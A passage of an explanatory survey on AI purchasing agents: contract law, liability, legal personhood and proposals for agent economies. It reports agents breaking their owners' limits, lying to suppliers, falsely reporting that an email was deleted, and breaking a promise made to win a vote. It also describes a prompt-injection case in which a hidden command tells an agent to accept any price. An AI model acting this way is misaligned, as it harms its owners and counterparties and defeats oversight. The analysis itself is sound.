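The agent may also accept a term its owner has forbidden. She tells it never to commit the workshop for more than three months, and it signs a two-year exclusive contract. If a human buyer had done this, the sawmill could argue that he had apparent authority, meaning that her own conduct had made it reasonable to think he could sign. Her private instruction wouldn't help her. She could answer that a two-year exclusive contract is an odd one for a buyer of single loads to sign, much as the engineer in the onion deal knew he was dealing with a snack shop.

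Article 8 would help her only if she could not reasonably have expected the agent to disobey, which becomes harder to claim as more people learn that agents ignore instructions. She would do better to tell the sawmill about the three-month limit before the agent starts buying, for example in a signed mandate that the sawmill can read. The sawmill then couldn't say that it had been misled.

In the last example, the sawmill falsely tells the agent that its only local rival has closed, and the agent agrees to pay $1,150 instead of $1,000. A buyer who relies on a lie like this can usually cancel the contract. In a 2007 case about car discounts, an English judge accepted that a false statement made to a machine can be a fraud on its owner, and rejected the kind of objection the sawmill might raise, that no person ever believed the lie. But if a stranger had spread the rumour and the sawmill was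 innocent, the reasoning in *Quoine* suggests that the contract would stand. The owner would have to pursue the stranger.

Prompt injection fits the law of misrepresentation less well, because a hidden command to accept any price isn't a false statement. Article 8 would cover it easily, since a seller who plants the command knows that the owner isn't expecting it. The owner would still have to prove that the command was there. The seller can quickly delete it from its website, so she needs an agent that keeps a copy of what it read.

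### Claims against the developer

An owner who has to honour a bad deal may want the developer to pay for it. The Model Law does not govern the relationship between them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps some users by treating software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date.

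The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A family might be able to claim the cost of recovering photographs that a defective agent erased, but not the price of tickets it bought for the wrong night. The workshop couldn't claim, because the directive compensates only individuals. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might include OpenClaw. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. For most bad bargains, the owner's claim against the developer therefore still depends on the contract between them.

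### The case for treating agents as tools

In 2006 Deborah DeMott, the American scholar who led the writing of the standard modern summary of agency law, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. On this view, the workshop's owner is bound by what her agent sends, just as she would be by an order she sent by fax, and courts can handle the exceptions with the existing law of mistake and fraud.

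The best argument for this position is that the owner can control the risk more easily than the sawmill can. She chose the agent, she can limit what it spends, and she keeps the profit when it does well. The sawmill sees only an order. If she is responsible for what the agent does, she has a reason to set the limits carefully.

Special rules for agents would also create a second body of contract law. An order for oak might bind the workshop if a clerk typed it but not if software did, and the sawmill often couldn't tell which had. UNCITRAL wanted to avoid this, and in its guide it assumes existing law can handle unexpected results. The Model Law also provides that using an automated system is no excuse for breaking the law or a contract. The owner of an agent that lied to suppliers, as several did in the Vending-Bench Arena, could therefore not avoid liability by blaming the model.

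Unlike a fax machine, an AI agent decides what to order. But employers already answer for employees whose decisions they can't fully predict, so unpredictability alone doesn't make it unfair to hold the agent's owner responsible. The comparison with employees is limited, though, because some of the legal tools employers use to control people don't work on software.

### Which assumptions fail for software

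In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that the comparison with simple machines is out of date because AI agents can already deceive people and withhold information. He finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong between an owner and an agent, but doubts that its usual remedies will work. It is possible to accept both his argument and the tool view, since his is mainly about the relationship between owner and agent and the tool view is mainly about what the owner owes the sawmill.

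Agency law assumes that an agent has something to lose, but an AI agent that owns nothing does not. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could train an agent to care about its own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver has pointed out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

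Some models act as though they fear punishment. Before turning down a price pact, Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival could report it. A warning in the agent's instructions might therefore affect what it does, but a court judgment two years later won't unless somebody retrains the model, restricts the agent or replaces it.

The duty of loyalty is based on the assumption that an agent may be tempted to serve itself. It forbids a human agent to take secret commissions, help the other side or misuse the principal's confidential information. Kolt sees limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Even without such interests, they can fail their users, for instance by passing on private information or favouring the company that built them. Telling an AI agent that it owes a duty achieves little by itself. Somebody has to turn loyalty into training and rules,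 and Kolt thinks this is on some level the same task as aligning AI with human goals.

One remedy he discusses is to presume that an agent was disloyal unless it can explain how its choice served the user. The workshop's agent would then have to justify buying oak for $1,030 when another sawmill charged $1,000. Because language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, the owner would need to check the agent's explanation against prices and delivery records.

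A human agent must also tell the principal any important facts the agent knows or should know. Researchers have no reliable way to establish what a model knows or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. The OpenClaw agent that falsely reported deleting an email would have breached this duty if it were a person. There may be no clear answer to whether it "knew" the report was false.

The rules on delegation are based on the assumption that agents appoint helpers fairly rarely. A human agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint one, except in an emergency when he can't reach her, and he is responsible for the helper's conduct. An AI agent can create a dozen helpers in a minute, but it can't take legal responsibility for any of them.

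The rules on interpreting instructions carry over better. A human agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask what the principal meant. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them more likely to ask. But each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save.

An owner also has powers over software that no employer has over staff. She, or a company acting for her, can read its logs, restore an earlier version and run repeated tests that could expose secret commissions. These powers may make up for some of the lost deterrence. Kolt doubts that monitoring will be enough when agents act at great speed and people can't interpret their decisions, and he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability. The case for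 this infrastructure is strongest for agents that work unattended for months, because test results become less reliable as an agent's notes and model change.

The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that this debate relies heavily on the common law, the tradition of England and its former colonies, and leaves out civil law and other systems. This gap matters in practice for agents that trade across borders. The workshop's agent, for example, may next deal with a sawmill in Germany, which has a civil law system.

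### Registration and legal personhood

Treating the agent as a tool helps a victim only if somebody can find its user, and MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous. Registration, one of the two options Hadfield and Koh set out, would require a named person or firm to answer for each agent. Lawmakers could add compulsory insurance, as they do for cars. If one agent in 1,000 caused a $50,000 loss each year, the average loss would be $50 per agent, so insurance might be affordable. But nobody yet has good figures for how often agents cause such losses, and thousands of copies of one model might fail in the same week.

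American agency law currently requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. One author covered in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* wants statutes to recognise computer programs as agents, and would identify the principal by who supervises the program and can directly control it. The rules on authority would then apply to the workshop's two-year contract directly instead of by analogy, and the owner would still pay.

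Full legal personhood goes further, letting the agent own assets, make contracts in its own name and be sued, as a company can. Legal scholars have debated this at least since Lawrence Solum's 1992 article. Its main attraction is that a haulier with an unpaid bill could claim against the agent's own funds without first working out whether the agent's owner, the company that deployed it or its developer was at fault. This would be most useful when the agent is still running after the business that set it up has closed.

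If the agent were a legal person, its own funds might be too small to compensate its victims. Suppose the owner gives it $10,000, takes out the profits every month and leaves it to cause a $50,000 loss. The victims would recover at most 20 cents on the dollar. A law could require more capital or insurance, but insurance could protect the haulier without making the agent a person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", then decided in 2020 that AI systems should not have legal personality. UNCITRAL's guide also rejects the idea.

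An owner who wants to limit her losses can already set up a limited company and let the agent run its business. The haulier would face the same risk of empty accounts but would at least have a named director to write to, and courts can sometimes make the people behind a company pay if they have used it to cheat its creditors.

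## Virtual agent economies: proposals for designing the whole market

A court judges one contract at a time, but some failures arise only when thousands of agents react to one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes ways to design the whole market in which agents trade. It reports no experiments.

### Four kinds of agent economy

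Tomašev and colleagues describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify such economies by origin and permeability. Someone may design the economy, or it may grow by accident as people adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is the extent to which it and the human economy affect each other.

Existing systems fit three of the four combinations easily. The fourth, a closed economy that nobody planned, is almost a contradiction, because closing an economy off takes planning. In the nearest case, an experiment from Zhang and Shang's *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents in a sealed simulation started making loans without being told to.

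| | Open to the human economy | Closed off from it |
|---|---|---|
| Grew by accident | OpenClaw agents on the public internet | Loans between agents in Zhang and Shang's simulation |
| Somebody designed it | Anthropic's Project Deal, where real belongings changed hands | Vending-Bench Arena and Magentic Marketplace |

Unless somebody intervenes, Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to arise by accident and to be open to the existing economy, which at the extreme just means agents taking part in that economy. A completely closed agent economy would be useless, because people outside it could not use anything it produced. No single company or regulator can set the degree of openness. If one bank refuses payments from agents, the agents will use another.

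One way to keep some separation is to give agents their own currency and limit how much of it anyone can exchange for dollars in a day. If the currency collapsed, its holders would lose what they had put in, but the daily limit would keep agents from quickly exchanging it all for dollars. This protection fails if businesses have borrowed real money against their agent currency, because their lenders would lose money too.

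### The 2010 flash crash

The main worry is a crash that starts among agents and spreads to everyone else. The paper's example is the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share indices, already down about 4% on the day, fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

According to an investigation by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment firm had started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and immediately resold them, mostly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

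The selling program did not distinguish this churning from real demand. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program following the 9% rule sells 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until the count reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived. The firm finished its sale in about 20 minutes, whereas a similar one earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

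The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. By then many firms had pulled out of the share market too. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that, like B2C2's fallback price, nobody had expected to be accepted. In 2017 the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues reported that high-frequency traders hadn't changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. Programs that were harmless on ordinary days therefore helped to worsen the crash.

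A language model takes seconds to make a decision that a trading program makes in a tiny fraction of a second, but that is still too fast for human supervision. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports on a June 2026 trial in California in which agents negotiated introductions for their owners. Negotiations that led to an accepted introduction typically lasted 4.9 seconds, while the two owners typically took 20 hours to agree to meet.

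The comparison holds best for things that agents can resell instantly, such as computing power or digital currency. Oak has to travel by lorry, so the workshop's agent can't buy and sell the same load a hundred times in a minute. A language model can also recognise that a share price of one cent is absurd, which the programs of 2010 could not. But agents that run on the same model may all sell for the same reason or act on the same false rumour. They would also be harder to stop if they made deals by email, because no single exchange would handle every order and be able to pause trading, as the futures exchange could.

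### An auction with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues' second worry is that inequality will grow as richer people buy better agents and get better deals. Their remedy adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwrecked people divide up an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to bid. The result is fair by his "envy test" if nobody prefers somebody else's bundle to their own. In the version for agents, every user gets the same amount of an agent currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time or access to data.

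Suppose three people must divide 30 daytime hours and 60 night-time hours on a shared server, and each person's agent has 100 credits. The workshop's owner needs only daytime hours, because sawmills answer during the day. A translator values one daytime hour as much as two at night. A student running long calculations doesn't care when they run.

If every hour cost 3.33 credits, the workshop's and translator's agents would each try to buy all 30 daytime hours. The auctioneer therefore raises the daytime price and lowers the night price until every hour has exactly one buyer, at 5 credits by day and 2.50 at night.

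| Agent's user | Daytime hours | Night-time hours | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop owner | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Translator | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Student | 0 | 40 | 100 |

None of the three envies another's bundle. The workshop owner has the most daytime hours, and the student has the most hours overall. To the translator, each bundle is worth as much as 40 night-time hours, so she has no reason to swap.

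This outcome depends on the agents bidding well. Suppose the student's agent wrongly assumes that he needs daytime hours and spends all his credits on them. The daytime price rises to 6.67 and the night-time price falls to 1.67. The student gets 15 hours instead of 40, the workshop gets 15 instead of 20, and the translator gets all 60 night-time hours. The student would much prefer the translator's bundle, so the auction fails the envy test even though everyone started with the same budget.

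Equal budgets also leave other differences in place. If the translator's agent runs on an old model that needs two hours for a document a newer one finishes in one, each of her hours produces half as much. The envy test compares hours, so it doesn't detect this. Project Deal gave every participant $100, but those with the weaker model still got worse prices. A rich user can also buy a private server. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that someone with no agent gets nothing.

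Better information can matter even more. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds. Each agent received a clue about the outcome every round. One agent's clues were always right, another's were wrong 10% of the time, and the third's were wrong 25% of the time. In all five runs, the best-informed agent finished with at least 99.9% of the money.

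Betting theory predicts a gap of this kind. If agents a and b spread their bets according to their beliefs, the difference between their growth rates equals the difference in their information:

G_a − G_b = I_a − I_b.

On Qian's scale, a perfect answer to a yes-or-no question is worth 0.693, and an answer that is wrong 10% of the time is worth 0.368. Over 40 rounds, the gap of 0.325 adds up to 13, and e¹³ is about 440,000. So an agent with perfect answers should end up with hundreds of thousands of times as much as a rival whose answers are wrong 10% of the time.

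Luck also made wealth unequal. In a second market, two agents with identical information finished with unequal wealth in two of the four runs that Qian could score, because they tended to stake everything and one bad bet could ruin them. Betting exaggerates the problem, since one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas a sale of oak can benefit both. But the result suggests that equal budgets won't stay equal for long unless somebody refills them.

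### Paying agents to pursue a public goal

Tomašev and colleagues use the economist Mariana Mazzucato's term "mission economy" for a market that a public body sets up around a goal. One pilot they suggest is a university's electricity grid. The university might pay credits to any agent that moves consumption away from the evening peak, so nobody would have to work out a schedule for the whole campus. A laboratory's agent, for example, might earn credits by running a freezer's defrost cycle at 3 a.m.

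Progress is difficult to measure. If the university pays for reductions compared with the previous day, an agent can run equipment for no reason on Monday and collect a reward for switching it off on Tuesday. The paper acknowledges this risk, along with the complaint that officials who define missions tend to favour particular industries and overlook side effects.

The payment also has to be large enough. In another experiment, Qian had groups of 20 agents choose repeatedly among 16 positions. One position had the highest private reward, and another, the target, had a bonus that stood for the public goal. The agents also earned a little extra for sitting near others. Whenever the bonus exceeded the highest private reward, all 20 agents moved to the target. With a bonus of 6 and a top private reward of 8.4, seven of eight groups settled at or near the position with the top private reward,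 and one settled near the target. Raising the bonus to 6.5 had no useful effect, but cutting the top private reward to 2.4 brought all eight groups to the target.

Qian takes this as a sign that interventions either switch such a population completely or do nothing. The comparison is uneven, because the first change raised the bonus by 8% and the second cut the private reward by 71%. The agents were also all copies of one model, and the extra payment for being with others encouraged them to crowd together. Still, a city that slowly raises a subsidy might see no response for months and then a larger one than it can handle.

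### Credentials and layers of oversight

Tomašev and colleagues propose making reputation portable through verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can carry from one market to another. A timber marketplace might certify that the workshop's agent has paid for 200 orders on time. A sawmill that has never dealt with the workshop can check the signature, but it has reason to believe the claim only if it trusts the marketplace. The credential also covers only the agent's past behavior, and the agent could behave differently if its model changes.

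In a market that gives everyone an equal budget, a person with 1,000 false accounts would collect 1,000 budgets. An agent identifier alone wouldn't prevent this, so the market also needs proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or vouching from other people.

Credentials can also protect private information. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. The workshop's agent could use one to show that it can afford $1,000 for a load of oak without revealing that its limit is $1,200. Some of the buying agents that Zhu and colleagues tested overpaid after disclosing their budgets. A zero-knowledge proof would remove one reason to disclose a budget, although an agent could still do so needlessly.

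Tomašev and colleagues suggest three layers of supervision. Software watches every transaction and flags suspicious ones, a second automated system can freeze an account while it gathers evidence, and people decide only the difficult cases. If agents make a million payments a day and the first layer flags 1% of them, the second layer receives 10,000 cases. If it settles 95% of those, people review the other 500 each day, which takes about 16 full-time staff at 15 minutes per case.

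The people see only what the software passes up, though. If each of the two automated layers wrongly clears 30% of the fraudulent payments that reach it, and their errors are independent, then 51% of the fraud gets through without a human looking at it. The design needs a way to test the lower layers, such as sending people a random sample of the payments the software cleared.

### Sovereign agents and separated powers

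Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to be economic equals of humans. Xu argues that an agent remains a tool as long as a person has to hold its bank account. In Xu's design, an agent creates its own identity on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The agent holds its own wallet and uses its earnings to pay for its computing power and electricity. The plan has five layers: hardware and energy, identity, the model and its tools, payments, and collective decision-making by agents.

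Smart contracts would replace courts. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds a payment and releases it when the seller meets a condition. This works well if one agent hires another for a calculation whose answer the program can check, but badly for a delivery of oak, because nothing on the blockchain shows whether the oak arrived. Xu lists this among the unsolved problems.

An agent that can create identities for free can cheat under one and then abandon it. If cheating would earn it $2,000 and its reputation is worth only $500 in future business, it profits by cheating and starting again under a new name. Xu proposes that agents post a deposit that victims could claim, but a deposit large enough to cover every possible loss would keep most agents out of the market.

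Xu also points out that an agent with money could hire people to do what its own safety training forbids. The proposed safeguards include limits on what an agent may buy, a second approval for large payments and an emergency stop. Each gives someone else power over the agent's wallet, so an agent that is safe enough to release may not be very sovereign. Xu would first hold the person who sponsors an agent liable, then gradually move to insurance and deposits, which postpones the question of legal personhood.

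Ruan has the opposite worry, that an agent which plans a task, carries it out and judges the result has nobody to stop it. He proposes dividing these roles among agents, based on the separation of powers in constitutional law. One group sets the rules for a task, a second does the work within them, and a third checks the result before anything irreversible happens. In the furniture workshop, one agent might write the purchasing limits, another order the oak, and a third compare the delivery with the order before releasing the payment.

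Both designs use a blockchain and differ mainly in whether an agent is accountable to other agents. Neither author has tested a working economy, and Ruan's example of settling cross-border payments is hypothetical. The separation between his three branches would be weaker than it looks if all three ran on one model, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did.

### Cheap bargaining over everyday conflicts

A more optimistic proposal, based on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase, would have agents settle disputes between neighbours. Suppose the furniture workshop runs a noisy sander at 7 a.m. The early start is worth $30 to the owner, and the lost sleep costs her neighbour $50. If she has a right to make noise, he can pay her $40 to wait, and both gain. If he has a right to quiet, she will offer him at most $30, which he will refuse. The sander stays off in both cases, and the initial right affects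 only whether he pays her.

That conclusion assumes bargaining costs nothing. If arranging and enforcing the deal costs $25, the $20 gain isn't worth pursuing, so if she has the right to make noise, she will. Governments handle many such conflicts by setting one rule for everybody.

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal agents could cut the cost of making a deal from thousands of dollars to pennies. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery lorry's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a high price for diesel fumes on that street, and the lorry's agent either pays or takes another road. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, the other agents drop their prices to clear the way. Unlike a flat ban on lorries, these prices can vary with the circumstances of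 each trip.

People still have an incentive to bluff when communication is easy. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests a club in which each resident privately names a minimum price and the club makes a single offer that pays everyone the same amount. He claims that residents then do best by being honest, but that depends on how the club sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the club asks for the highest figure for each of them. If the third owner claims to need $40,000 and the developer can afford $120,000, each owner gets $40,000 instead of $30,000. Krier also proposes charging people a fee based on the price they name, which would make bluffing more expensive.

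The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep private what an item is worth to them, and it's uncertain whether a deal would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. This also applies to AI agents, however fast they negotiate.

*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes another obstacle, which arises in larger groups. Suppose three neighbours can gain $120 by cooperating, while any two of them can gain $90 without the third. However they divide the $120, some pair gets no more than $80 and would do better to leave and share the $90. The third neighbour then tempts one of the pair back with a better offer, and the bargaining never settles. Agents could repeat this cycle every few seconds. Coase knew of such examples and thought they had little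 practical importance.

### Unequal means and rights that are not for sale

Bargaining favours people who can afford to refuse. If residents of a wealthy street ask $50 for each diesel lorry that passes and residents of a poor street accept $2, the lorries will use the poor street, and the poorer residents will breathe the fumes even though everyone agreed to the deal. Krier accepts that the starting rights affect who ends up richer and even which deals people make, and he would leave those rights to law and democratic politics. He also suggests equal votes on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, and public vouchers for agents so that poor residents have competent representation. The vouchers would improve the quality of the bargaining, but poor residents would still need the money.

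One reader objected on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, that a rich person's agent might cheat the payment system and that agents may differ in ability more than people do. Krier proposes to counter corruption with automated audits and a public record of offers. These would help against bribery, but less against an agent clever enough to fool the auditor.

Paying people for restraint also invites threats. Someone could buy a leaf blower just to collect money for leaving it off, and an agent could send the same threat to 10,000 households at almost no cost. A legal right to quiet would stop this, but only if the law established it before the bargaining began.

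Some deals should probably not be open to bargaining. The parents of the child with asthma might accept the $2 without the child's agreement, and a landlord might take the money while the tenants breathe the fumes. Krier would keep the criminal law as an outer limit, and says that no price can make it acceptable for someone to risk a man-made pandemic. Many deals within that limit would still affect health, privacy or safety at work, where existing law often forbids people to sell their protection because it expects them to sell out of need. Agents strengthen the case for such rules because they could put all these protections up for sale at once.

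### Economic behaviour under scarcity

The proposals so far assume that people will set agents up to trade. Zhang and Shang tested whether agents develop economic relations when nobody tells them how to behave. They ran 24 small simulated worlds, each with six identical agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and a little more each time it used its model, and dropped out at zero. The only way to earn energy was to solve one of three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, give energy away and vote for a leader.

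In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and made 86 transfers, although two worlds had none. The average agent lasted about 11 of the 25 days. Some transfers were loans. Thirty of the 34 transfers to agents too poor to pay the next day's charge kept the recipient going for at least another day.

In half of these worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the others, the leader had only a title and software assigned the puzzles at random. Real authority increased inequality, partly because leaders gave themselves much more work than chance would have. But fewer puzzles went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. Only about 10 of the 400 possible ways of labelling the worlds would have produced such a large difference in inequality, which just meets the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The result gives Ruan's idea some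 support, since leaders with the power to allocate work used it for their own benefit.

One candidate promised another agent a task, with first pick of the category, in return for its vote. The candidate won, gave the three tasks to other agents, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

In four further worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, the agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matched worlds. They still promised tasks in exchange for votes. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference, so the behaviour seems to have come more from the rules of the world than from the wording of the prompt.

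The agents had learned about loans and elections from human writing, and the software gave them buttons for transfers and votes, so it would be an overstatement to say that an economy arose from nothing. The claim that agents need productive work before they will trade is the weakest, because it rests on a single world without puzzles. Agents in that world made no transfers, but they had little reason to give each other energy, since they still had some to spare when they reached a limit on the use of their models and dropped out.

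### Which proposals anyone has tried

The largest trial of these ideas among real people took place at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California, where 239 personal agents answered questions about the programme, signed their owners up for talks and negotiated with one another. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, which reports on the trial, names Krier's essay as an inspiration.

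The negotiations were mostly about whom to meet. The software found 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them; 147 led to a conversation. The Cosmos Institute, which helped run the trial and published these results, doesn't report how many conversations were worth having. It also doesn't report any case in which agents settled a conflict between neighbours by payment, so Krier's central idea remains untested in this trial.

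Agents did control some money. Residents created 82 AI representatives with written values, and these representatives judged 35 proposals for a community fund. In each of ten rounds, every representative that took part estimated how much good different amounts of funding would do, and a program combined the estimates to allocate $1,000. The money went to projects including a sauna, a medical imaging study and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. No owner had to confirm the result. One owner said their representative had voted much as they would have, but another had to correct a vote. This resembles a small mission economy more than an equal-budget auction, because the representatives gave opinions and had no budgets to spend.

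Other parts of these designs already exist separately. The village offered a service to prove that a real person was behind an agent, and x402 lets an agent pay from a digital wallet, though a person has usually set up the wallet. Stock exchanges have used automatic trading pauses for years. The designs by Xu and Ruan combine many such parts, but neither paper reports testing them together.

The village also ran into the problem that auctions are meant to solve. All the agents shared one supply of language model credits, and they used it up by serving their owners diligently. An equal allowance for each agent would have stopped a few heavy users from draining the supply, and an auction could have let an owner with an urgent request buy credits from one who was asleep.
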